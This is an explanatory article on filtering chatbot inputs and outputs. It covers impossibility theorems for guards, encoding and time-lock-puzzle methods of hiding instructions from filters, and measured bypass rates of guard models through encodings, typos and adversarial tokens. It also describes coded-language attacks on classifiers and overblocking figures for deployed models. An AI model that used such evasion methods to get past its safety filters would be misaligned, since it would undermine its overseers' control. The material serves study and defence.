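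Silent blocking, as on WeChat, gives the adversary no notice that an attempt failed. It is less useful for a chatbot, because the adversary receives the reply and will notice if it is missing. On social platforms, people can check from another account. Ibrahim and Girmay cite a US survey in which 42% of users who thought a platform was secretly limiting their reach had checked this way, and 44% had relied on a drop in engagement, which can also mean that people didn't like the post. Honest users who don't know about a block can't appeal it, and those who wrongly suspect one may start censoring themselves.

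Delaying the filter's verdicts slows an adversary's search for wording that passes. If each verdict takes a day, a search that needs 20 rounds of feedback takes 20 days, although the adversary can try many wordings in each round. An insurer might be able to delay its verdicts this long, but a chatbot's customers would leave if they had to wait a day for a reply.

In response to the Designer images, Microsoft warned that users who repeatedly tried to break its rules could lose access. This threat deters people who value their account, but not those who can easily open another. Requiring proof of identity would make new accounts harder to get, but every honest customer would also have to provide a passport or phone number before asking even a simple question.

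## Whether a complete filter is possible

Suspending accounts and delaying verdicts slow down an adversary, but a patient one may still find wording that passes. A complete filter would end the search by stopping every forbidden output and passing every permitted one, so its leak rate and overblocking would both be zero. A filter can avoid all leaks by blocking everything, or all overblocking by passing everything, but researchers have given three arguments that no filter can always avoid both. The arguments rest on different assumptions, and none is needed to explain why ordinary rewordings get past a short blocklist.

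### Policies that no program can decide

Amer and colleagues, who treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts, add these definitions:

- A **generator** is a program that turns a request and some random choices into a text. It is full if every finite string of characters is a possible output.
- A **guard** is a program that reads the request and the output, always finishes, and either blocks the output or passes it.
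- A guard is **sound** if it blocks every forbidden output, **permissive** if it passes every permitted output, and **exact** if it does both.

A blocklist filter is a guard whose decision doesn't depend on the request. A second language model that judges the first one's replies is also a guard, so the theorem applies to both.

A policy is decidable if some program can take any text, always finish, and correctly answer whether the policy forbids it. Amer and colleagues prove that, for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

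If a program can decide the policy, that program can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists and someone wants to know whether the policy forbids a text *w*. The guard only has to be right about outputs that the generator can produce for the given request, so they first need a request that can lead to *w*. They try every combination of request and random choices in order until the generator produces *w*. This search always ends because the generator is full. They then run the guard on that request and *w*, and its output shows whether the policy forbids *w*. This procedure is a program that decides the policy, so a policy that no program can decide has no exact guard.

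Every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only 50, a programmer could add a table of 50 corrections and make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. A guard that lets no forbidden text through therefore blocks infinitely many permitted texts. Adding randomness doesn't help, because any randomised guard is wrong at least half the time on some output.

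Undecidable policies are easy to construct. Suppose the shop's assistant can write small programs for the order system, and the policy forbids any program that issues a refund. Take any program *P* that issues no refunds, and add a line at the end that issues one. The new program issues a refund only if *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every *P*, whether it will finish, so no guard can enforce this policy exactly.

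By contrast, any finite list or mathematically regular set of banned phrasings is decidable, because a simple program can check a text against it in one step per character. The filter that blocks "refund" therefore exactly enforces the policy "no reply may contain the word 'refund'". Combination rules are also finite lists, so a computer can enforce Medicare's pair table exactly.

Most of the blocklist and pair-rule leaks described so far therefore happened because the lists covered less than the operators meant to forbid. Apart from faults such as the out-of-date claims software, the programs enforced their lists correctly. Normalisation and stemming reduce leaks because they effectively add entries to the list.

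The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the model can produce every finite string. Deployed models stop at some maximum length, which makes the set of forbidden outputs finite and therefore decidable, so an exact guard exists, as Amer and colleagues acknowledge. But the operator still has to find that guard. If replies can have up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible replies, far too many to list with a verdict for each. Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, no single method can produce the right guard for every length limit. A particular system might still have an exact guard that takes little compute.

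The theorem sets no minimum for the average error either. A guard's infinitely many mistakes could all be on texts of a million words or more, which the shop's assistant never writes. Nobody has shown that "never promise a refund" is undecidable, and the shop would first have to specify which replies count as promises. Amer and colleagues prove a result about outputs that lead a recipient to do harm, but they assume a recipient that can run any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

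### Meaning that survives encoding

In *Position* (2024), the published version of their 2023 paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues make two arguments about filters that judge meaning. The first uses Rice's theorem, which generalises the refund-program example. If some programs do a certain thing, such as damage files, and others don't, no method can correctly tell for every program whether it does. A filter therefore can't reliably recognise all the malicious software that a model might write.

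Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, and that adversaries may be unable to find the cases a filter gets wrong. They cite malware detection as evidence that judging programs is also hard in practice.

Their second argument works even for very short outputs. It has three premises:

1. If the policy forbids a reply, it also forbids any reversible encoding of that reply that the recipient can undo.
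2. The model can apply any encoding that the user describes.
3. The filter sees only the reply and does not know which encoding the user has in mind, if any.

Suppose the shop permits "Have a nice day" and forbids "We will refund you". An encoding could swap these two sentences and leave every other text unchanged. A customer who has asked for this encoding will read "Have a nice day" as a promise of a refund. The filter cannot rule this out, so it has to block "Have a nice day". The same is true of every other permitted reply, so if the shop forbids even one reply, the filter must block them all.

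Length doesn't matter because the swap needs only two texts. This is consistent with the existence of an exact guard for outputs of limited length because the two results define a policy differently. Amer and colleagues define it as a fixed set of texts, while Glukhov and colleagues make it depend on what the recipient can decode, so the same sentence can be forbidden for one customer and permitted for another. A filter whose only input is the sentence cannot distinguish these cases.

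The proof rules out a guarantee that nothing will leak, but it gives no reason to expect many leaks, because it treats a remote possibility as if it were a certainty. Nearly everyone who reads "Have a nice day" takes it as a pleasantry, so a shop that can accept a small leak rate can let the phrase through.

It also assumes that the recipient knows the code and wants to undo it. This is plausible for someone seeking forbidden information, which is just as useful after decoding. It fits the refund rule less well, because the shop is worried about customers who rely on a promise. The shop could reasonably decide that a reply in a code the customer invented is not a promise, in which case the first premise is false.

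The swap in the example also requires the user to know in advance which replies the filter permits. Glukhov and colleagues expect real adversaries to lack this knowledge and use a general-purpose cipher instead. The encoded reply may look like gibberish, which a filter can block. A filter that also checks the request may detect the instructions for encoding the reply, and Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result does not cover such filters.

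The second premise has become more plausible as models have improved. Glukhov and colleagues say that it may not hold for a language model working alone but does hold for one that can run code. They also describe an exchange in which GPT-4-turbo gave encrypted unsafe replies that other models did not recognise as harmful.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) extends this argument to replies that contain no code. An adversary may be able to infer forbidden information from several harmless answers. The paper therefore proposes measuring how much a model's answers help someone infer forbidden information, instead of judging each answer separately. According to the paper, defences against such inference will make the model less useful to honest users.

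### A filter with less time than the model

An exact filter may exist but be too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, using time-lock puzzles, in which a message is quick to hide but slow to recover.

In a design from 1996, a solver opens the puzzle by squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *n*. With *n* = 33 and a starting value of 2, five squarings give 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can use these factors to calculate the final value directly. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. In a real puzzle, *n* is too large to factor and the maker chooses the number of squarings. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that no shortcut exists without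 the factors.

The main theorem concerns filters on requests. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that harmless requests are varied, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. Under these assumptions, there are models and harmful requests for which no such filter can tell the harmful requests from harmless ones. The user hides the harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle inside an ordinary-looking request, and the model has enough time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't. Unlike in the encoding argument, the user and the model don't need a shared secret.

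The assumption about speed is realistic. Ball and colleagues note that guard models are usually much smaller than the models they check, because a large guard would add delay and cost. In an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), they say that an operator with a filter as powerful as the model would have to make the filter itself safe.

The result for filters on replies holds in a narrower setting. A filter can be unable to distinguish harmful replies from ordinary ones even if it runs for longer than the model. But the proof constructs the definition of harm along with the model. Determining whether a reply is harmful requires a computation too long for the filter, and neither the filter nor the model can look up the answer. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They have in mind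 harder cases, such as a complex business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain clients.

One objection is that nobody would build a model like the one in the proof, which looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues call its behaviour "stylized" but reply that an outside filter should work for any model, so one counterexample defeats a general guarantee. The earlier version also points out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have later become real ones. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had once seemed artificial. These replies give good reason to distrust a guarantee, but they don't show how often ordinary models and filters fail.

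Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts and two guard models. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts and ShieldGemma let through 79%. After the researchers encoded the prompts, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88% and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%, depending on the encoding. The encodings take little computing to undo, so the experiment shows that small classifiers often miss what a larger model can decode, but it does not test the theorem itself.

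Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, gave filters more computing by letting them query a model more times and choose among its replies. As the number of queries rose, the rate of harmful replies fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. Dutt and colleagues suggest that such filters cannot remove all the harm. However, they used keywords to identify harmful replies, so harmless replies containing those keywords could produce the same plateau even if the filter caught everything harmful.

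This has little to do with ordinary rephrasing. "You will get your money back" takes no more computing to understand than "We will refund you", and a language model checking the reply could recognise both in the time available. Some rewordings require a little reasoning, but far less than the long computation in the proof. For example, a filter would have to subtract to detect that "Your £40 order will end up costing you £40 less" promises a full refund. The theorem is about the hardest possible cases, so it can't be used to estimate how many everyday promises a blocklist will miss.

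The proof also depends on unproved cryptographic assumptions. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems, so it is unclear whether the findings affect the 1996 puzzle. Other researchers have designed time-lock puzzles based on different mathematical problems, so a break in one design would not necessarily overturn the result.

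### What the arguments leave possible

| Argument | What it assumes | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decidability | The model can produce every finite text, and no program can decide the policy | A filter with no leaks and no overblocking | Exact enforcement of lists, exact filters for outputs of limited length, and low average error |
| Encoding | The model can apply any encoding, the recipient may be able to undo it, and the filter sees only the reply | A guarantee about what the reply means to its recipient | Exact enforcement of fixed wordings, and low leak rates among ordinary users |
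| Computing power, for requests | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter is much faster than the model | A fast filter that works for every model | Good filters for particular models, and filters with as much computing time as the model |
| Computing power, for replies | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm emerges only after a long computation | An efficient filter for every model and every definition of harm | Filters for harm that is quick to recognise |

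Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability. This goes further than their theorems, which show that much weaker filters fail in some cases. The theorems do not show that equal resources would be enough, or that every operator needs to devote that much.

### Why a requirement should state an error rate

No test can confirm that a filter meets a rule such as "the assistant must never promise a refund", because a small leak rate could go undetected even in a long run. Amer and colleagues recommend a tolerated error rate, which can be tested. It also makes explicit that whoever builds the filter has to trade leaks against overblocking. If the policy doesn't specify the balance, an engineer will end up choosing it.

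A filter can in principle achieve a low error rate even when the policy is undecidable and the impossibility theorem rules out a perfect filter. Suppose the shop finds a finite set of replies that covers more than 99% of what its assistant writes. Someone judges each reply in the set, and the filter passes those that the policy permits and blocks everything else. If the judgments are right, this allowlist lets through no forbidden replies and wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of all replies. Amer and colleagues prove that such a set exists for any pattern of use and any error tolerance above zero. The set may be far too large to review, however, and no single program can judge every such set if the policy is undecidable.

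The requirement also has to name the pattern of use, because the 1% would no longer hold if customers started asking different questions. And it needs a separate figure for adversaries. Suppose a share *α* of conversations are with adversaries, each of whom gets a forbidden reply past the filter with probability *σ*, and each such reply costs at least *λ*. The expected loss per conversation is then at least

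*α* × *σ* × *λ*.

An adversary who makes 50 independent tries, each with a 5% chance of success, succeeds 92% of the time. If one conversation in 1,000 is with such an adversary and each promise costs the shop £40, the shop loses at least £368 per 10,000 conversations, even if the filter never leaks with honest customers.

The shop could therefore write its requirement like this:

- In ordinary customer conversations, the filter lets through no more than 1% of replies that promise a refund and stops no more than 2% of permitted replies.
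- When testers who know the list have 50 tries each, no more than 5% of them obtain a promise.
- Two trained employees judge which replies are promises, and a named manager reviews the mistakes.

Testers could check the two leak limits with the rule of three. They would need 300 independent promises with no leaks for the 1% limit, and 60 independent testers with no successes for the 5% limit.

Amer and colleagues argue that blocking more isn't automatically safer, because the blocked text may include a warning or a remedy. This is their answer to an objection some operators will raise, that a stated rate sounds like permission to fail and that some leaks are too harmful to tolerate at any rate. If the shop's filter blocks "I cannot promise a refund", for example, the customer doesn't get the correct answer and may assume that the money is coming.

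It can still be reasonable to require that a system never take a certain action. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a specified action if it sees every action and can stop each one in time, even when it is impossible to determine from a program's text what the program will do. The shop can therefore require that its assistant never issue a refund, and have the payment system reject the command. It cannot prevent promises this way, because the customer receives the promise as soon as the text arrives, so the monitor would have to judge the wording before the text is sent.

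## Ways to reduce leakage and what they cost

A shop that blocks only the word "refund" can reduce its leaks by adding entries or matching them more loosely. It can also compare replies with example sentences, have a trained model judge each reply, or limit the assistant to approved replies. The table lists these methods, starting with those most like a plain list.

| Repair | Leaks it closes | Leaks it leaves | What it wrongly blocks |
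|---|---|---|---|
| More entries | Wordings someone has already thought of | New wordings | Harmless uses of the added words |
| Looser matching | Misspellings and other forms of listed words | Synonyms and descriptions | Words that resemble listed ones |
| Similarity to examples | Many rewordings of a listed sentence | Rewordings far from every example | Denials and other sentences on the same topic |
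| Classifier or model judge | Many wordings nobody listed | Disguised text and unfamiliar wordings | Harmless text on sensitive subjects |
| Allowlist or fixed format | Any wording nobody approved | Approved replies that mean something else in context | Useful replies that nobody approved |

### More entries and looser matching

A shop that listed every wording in its collection of 1,000 promises would still miss about 12% of future promises, according to the Good–Turing estimate. Adding an entry made of ordinary words, such as "back in your account", would stop some of the missed promises, but it would also block harmless messages such as "Your loyalty points are back in your account".

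Looser matching, including normalisation and stemming, lets one entry cover many spellings but also produces more accidental matches. Programmers call mistakes like Weibo's censoring of "potato" the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscene word.

Accidental matches can affect some groups more than others. When Google researchers built C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, they discarded every page that contained a word on a public list of obscene terms. Dodge and colleagues found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that this disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including harmless pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Chatbot users can complain when a reply is blocked, but the writers of these pages had no way of knowing that a filter had removed them.

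Adding entries quickly during a crisis can block useful information. The South China Morning Post's *How WeChat censored even neutral messages about the coronavirus in China* describes Citizen Lab tests from the first six weeks of 2020, in which WeChat blocked at least 516 keyword combinations directly related to the virus. One combined "pneumonia", "Wuhan" and "Beijing" with the name and title of China's premier, who had visited Wuhan. Others referred neutrally to government policies on the outbreak. This was overblocking if WeChat's policy was to stop false rumours, but not if it was to limit all discussion of how China's leaders responded.

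### A separate threshold for each listed sentence

A similarity filter blocks replies that are close in meaning to a listed sentence, but someone has to decide how close is too close. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, describe a way to set this threshold separately for each entry. They ran a public contest in which 839 people wrote emails designed to make a simulated email assistant send a message its user had not requested. Before the second round, the organisers built a "conformal blocklist" to stop people from reusing successful attacks from the first round with small changes. It checked incoming emails, but the same method could check a chatbot's replies:

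1. Take a listed sentence, such as "We will refund you", and have a language model write *k* paraphrases of it.
2. Use an embedding model to measure the distance between the listed sentence and each paraphrase. A short distance means a similar meaning.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate, *α*, and sort the distances from shortest to longest. The threshold is the distance at position (1 − *α*)(*k* + 1), rounded up.
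4. Do the same for every other listed sentence.
5. Block a new sentence if its distance from any listed sentence is within that sentence's threshold.

With 19 paraphrases and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the 19th distance, the longest. At 10%, it is the 18th. (The paper prints the comparison in step 5 the other way round, apparently by mistake, since that would block everything unlike the list.)

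A separate threshold for each entry helps because some sentences have more varied paraphrases than others. Suppose the paraphrases of one entry all lie within 0.1 of it, while those of another lie up to 0.4 away. A single threshold of 0.1 would miss many paraphrases of the second entry, and one of 0.4 would block many unrelated sentences near the first.

The method guarantees that the filter will miss a new paraphrase of a listed sentence with probability at most *α*. Suppose the same language model writes a 20th paraphrase of "We will refund you". Its distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it is the largest is 1 in 20, or 5%. This is an average over possible sets of paraphrases. For a particular set of 19, the true miss rate can be higher, and there is about a 14% chance that it exceeds 10%.

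The guarantee applies only if future paraphrases come from the same program, used in the same way, as the paraphrases used to set the threshold. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it does not cover people who adapt their attacks to the filter or generate them differently. The shop's assistant doesn't write promises by paraphrasing a list, so the 5% would not apply to it either. The shop could set thresholds using promises its assistant had written, but it would have to do this again whenever the assistant or the customers' questions changed.

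There is also no guarantee about overblocking, and a threshold wide enough to catch distant paraphrases will probably catch denials as well.

The organisers used the longest distance as the threshold for each sentence, but they also upgraded the other defences for the second round, so the contest did not measure how well the blocklist worked. Nobody beat the combined defences when they protected GPT-4o mini, but Abdelnabi and colleagues cannot say how much of this was due to the blocklist.

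Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem when they screen for altered versions of known threats. WBHM reports in *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that researchers used AI to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins. Thousands of variants passed screening before a software update, according to Microsoft's summary of *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The size of the improvement is unclear because the figure from before the update is a count of variants of all kinds, while the later figure is a detection rate for the most dangerous ones.

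### Classifiers and model judges

A trained model can recognise a promise that resembles nothing on a list, but how well it does so varies widely. Abdelnabi and colleagues reran their detectors on emails that had got the assistant to use its email tool. Two versions of Microsoft's text classifier caught 60% and 68% of the emails from the first round, while a language model prompted to act as a judge caught 99.4%. On the second round's emails, the classifiers caught 43% and 49%, and the judge caught 96.5%.

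The judge also raised more false alarms. It flagged 5% of a sample of 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, while the classifier flagged none. Work emails often contain instructions such as "please send the report", which can look like an attack. Counting an email as an attack whenever any of the detectors flagged it increased the false alarm rate to 10%.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on both requests and replies. It used ten jailbreak techniques on seven language models and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one of six filters. But one of the six was Meta's PromptGuard, which also flagged every harmless prompt. The table shows the filters' results on 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on similar topics, none of them disguised. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the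 filter caught, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.

| Filter | Recall | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| OpenAI's o3, as a judge | 99% | 14% | 88% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% | 89% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 94% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 94% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% | 87% |

Filters that did well on plain prompts did not always do well on jailbreaks. For one jailbreak technique, GradSafe let through every attempt on several models. Llama Guard let through up to 48% of attempts, depending on the technique and model, and o3 no more than 9%. These figures include attempts that the model itself refused. But o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one US cent per conversation, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

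The filters still reacted to individual words. For example, they flagged a harmless request for a tutorial on how bomb technology had evolved in recent decades.

Most of the jailbreaks in that study were designed to fool chatbots, not filters. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) tested attacks on 15 guard models directly. Adding a single token, chosen by an automated search against the guard model, got unsafe prompts past the models 44.5% of the time on average. Simpler changes also worked. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of the original unsafe prompts, 20% with the most effective kind of typo for each prompt, and 32% with indirect rewording.

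IBM's four Granite Guardian models seemed much more robust. When the researchers replaced letters with look-alike symbols, these models missed at most 1% of the unsafe prompts. But they also flagged 92% to 99% of safe prompts altered the same way, so they were probably reacting to the symbols rather than the meaning. This would be a serious fault in a filter on customers' messages, which often contain misspellings. It would matter less in a filter on replies, because the shop's assistant shouldn't need to use look-alike symbols. The study used only 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts, all in English, and Bassani and Sanchez warn that more deceptive prompts could get through more often.

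### Why most blocked outputs can be harmless

Half of the prompts in Xin and colleagues' table were harmful, but violations are usually much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 violates the policy, and a filter catches 95% of violations and wrongly stops 0.5% of permitted outputs. Here is what happens to a million outputs:

| | Filter stops | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
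| Violating outputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Permitted outputs | About 5,000 | About 994,900 | 999,900 |

Only about 1.9% of the blocked outputs (95 of roughly 5,095) are violations. With *b*, *L* and *o* standing for the same quantities as in the formula for the leaked share,

share of blocked outputs that violate = *b*(1 − *L*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *L*) + (1 − *b*)*o*].

The same calculation for Llama Guard, with 96% recall and 6% false alarms, gives a precision of about 0.16%, compared with 94% in the table. For half of the blocked outputs to be violations, the filter in the example would have to block no more than about 1 in 10,500 permitted outputs.

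The filter is still useful even though few of the outputs it blocks are violations, because it cuts leaks from 100 to 5. But if employees took a minute to review each blocked output, they would spend 85 hours finding 95 violations.

### Classifiers on frontier models

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier design, one classifier checked the request and another checked the reply without seeing the request. Testers got past this design by having Claude answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the request.

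Anthropic then had one classifier read the request and reply together. This was harder to fool but used more compute, so the company added a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the numbers Claude already produces internally while writing. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the probe only sends suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to the second classifier.

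| System | Computing cost, compared with the earlier design | High-risk attacks found | Real queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counted as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Testers found only one such attack in 198,000 attempts, compared with the three or four expected at the earlier design's rate. This is encouraging but could be luck. The number of attacks found also depends on who is testing. No one in the paid testing programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the version with two stages and no probe. Experts outside the programme found universal attacks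 on that version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The fall in cost is much clearer than the gain in robustness. False alarms are also rare, since the final system flagged only 1 query in 2,000 during a month of real traffic. But if 1 query in 10,000 was harmful, at least four-fifths of those flags were false alarms.

Anthropic accepted much more overblocking when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set the classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. A blocked request goes to a less capable model instead of going unanswered. At launch, this happened to almost all questions about biology. A journalist found that "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever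 seen*. When testers counted refusals as failures, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers found a technique that bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't measure how often a new one would succeed.

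Retraining can also reduce overblocking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind its biology classifier and retraining it, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests but gave no leak rate for either version, so the change may have let more harmful requests through. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% less often than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own tests.

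### Allowlists and fixed formats

Suppose the shop limits its assistant to 200 approved replies, with blanks for details such as the delivery date. The assistant chooses a reply by number, and ordinary software fills in the blanks from the order database. The software rejects any number that isn't on the list, so no rewording can get through.

An approved reply can still leak if the assistant uses it after the wrong question. "Yes, that's right" is harmless after "Is my parcel due on Friday?" but becomes a promise after "So I'll get my £40 back?" The shop can avoid this by approving only complete statements, such as "Your parcel is due on Friday." It also needs to restrict what can go in each blank, because otherwise the assistant could write a promise there.

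The main drawback is that the approved replies don't answer every question. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and the 200 replies are enough for 90% of them, employees have to handle the other 1,000. At five minutes each, that is about 83 hours of work a day.

The shop could instead use fixed replies only for conversations about money. If a customer's message contains "refund", "money", "charge" or "return", the assistant sends an approved reply saying that it can't promise a refund and that an employee will answer. A false match is less of a problem than in a filter that blocks the reply, because a customer who only wanted to return a kettle still gets help from an employee. But a customer who asks "Can you put this right?" uses none of those words, so the assistant would answer freely and might promise a refund.

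### When a plain list is the right tool

A plain list works well when the policy concerns an exact string. If the shop wants to keep an internal password out of its assistant's replies, a list can catch the exact password, and a version with one wrong letter usually won't work. Account numbers and web addresses are similar. Personal names are less suitable because people share them, which is why ChatGPT's name filter in 2024 blocked answers about the wrong people.

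Lists also suit closed vocabularies, such as Medicare's procedure codes, where every permitted item comes from a known set. The operator still has to decide which combinations to forbid and update the list, as CMS does every quarter.

Lists are useful for urgent repairs because a new entry can take effect within minutes, whereas Anthropic needed several weeks to revise its biology classifier. The shop should give an urgent entry an expiry date and use the leaked replies to improve a classifier or the assistant itself. Otherwise it may accumulate many entries that block harmless replies and that nobody remembers adding.

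A list can also serve as a cheap first layer that decides which replies a slower model should judge. Suppose a broad list matches 98% of promises and 5% of permitted replies, and only the matching replies go to a judge with the 95% catch rate and 0.5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example. If the two make mistakes independently, the combined filter performs as follows:

| | Judge reads everything | Judge reads only what the list matches |
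|---|---|---|
| Replies the judge reads | 100% | About 5% |
| Leak rate | 5% | 6.9% |
| Permitted replies blocked | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| Share of blocked replies that violate, if 1 in 10,000 does | 1.9% | 27% |

The real improvement would probably be smaller, because permitted replies that mention refunds are the ones a judge is most likely to misclassify as promises. The leak rate rises because a promise that contains no listed word never reaches the judge. A list that selects replies for the judge should therefore include common words such as "money", "card" and "account", which would be far too broad for a list that blocks replies by itself.
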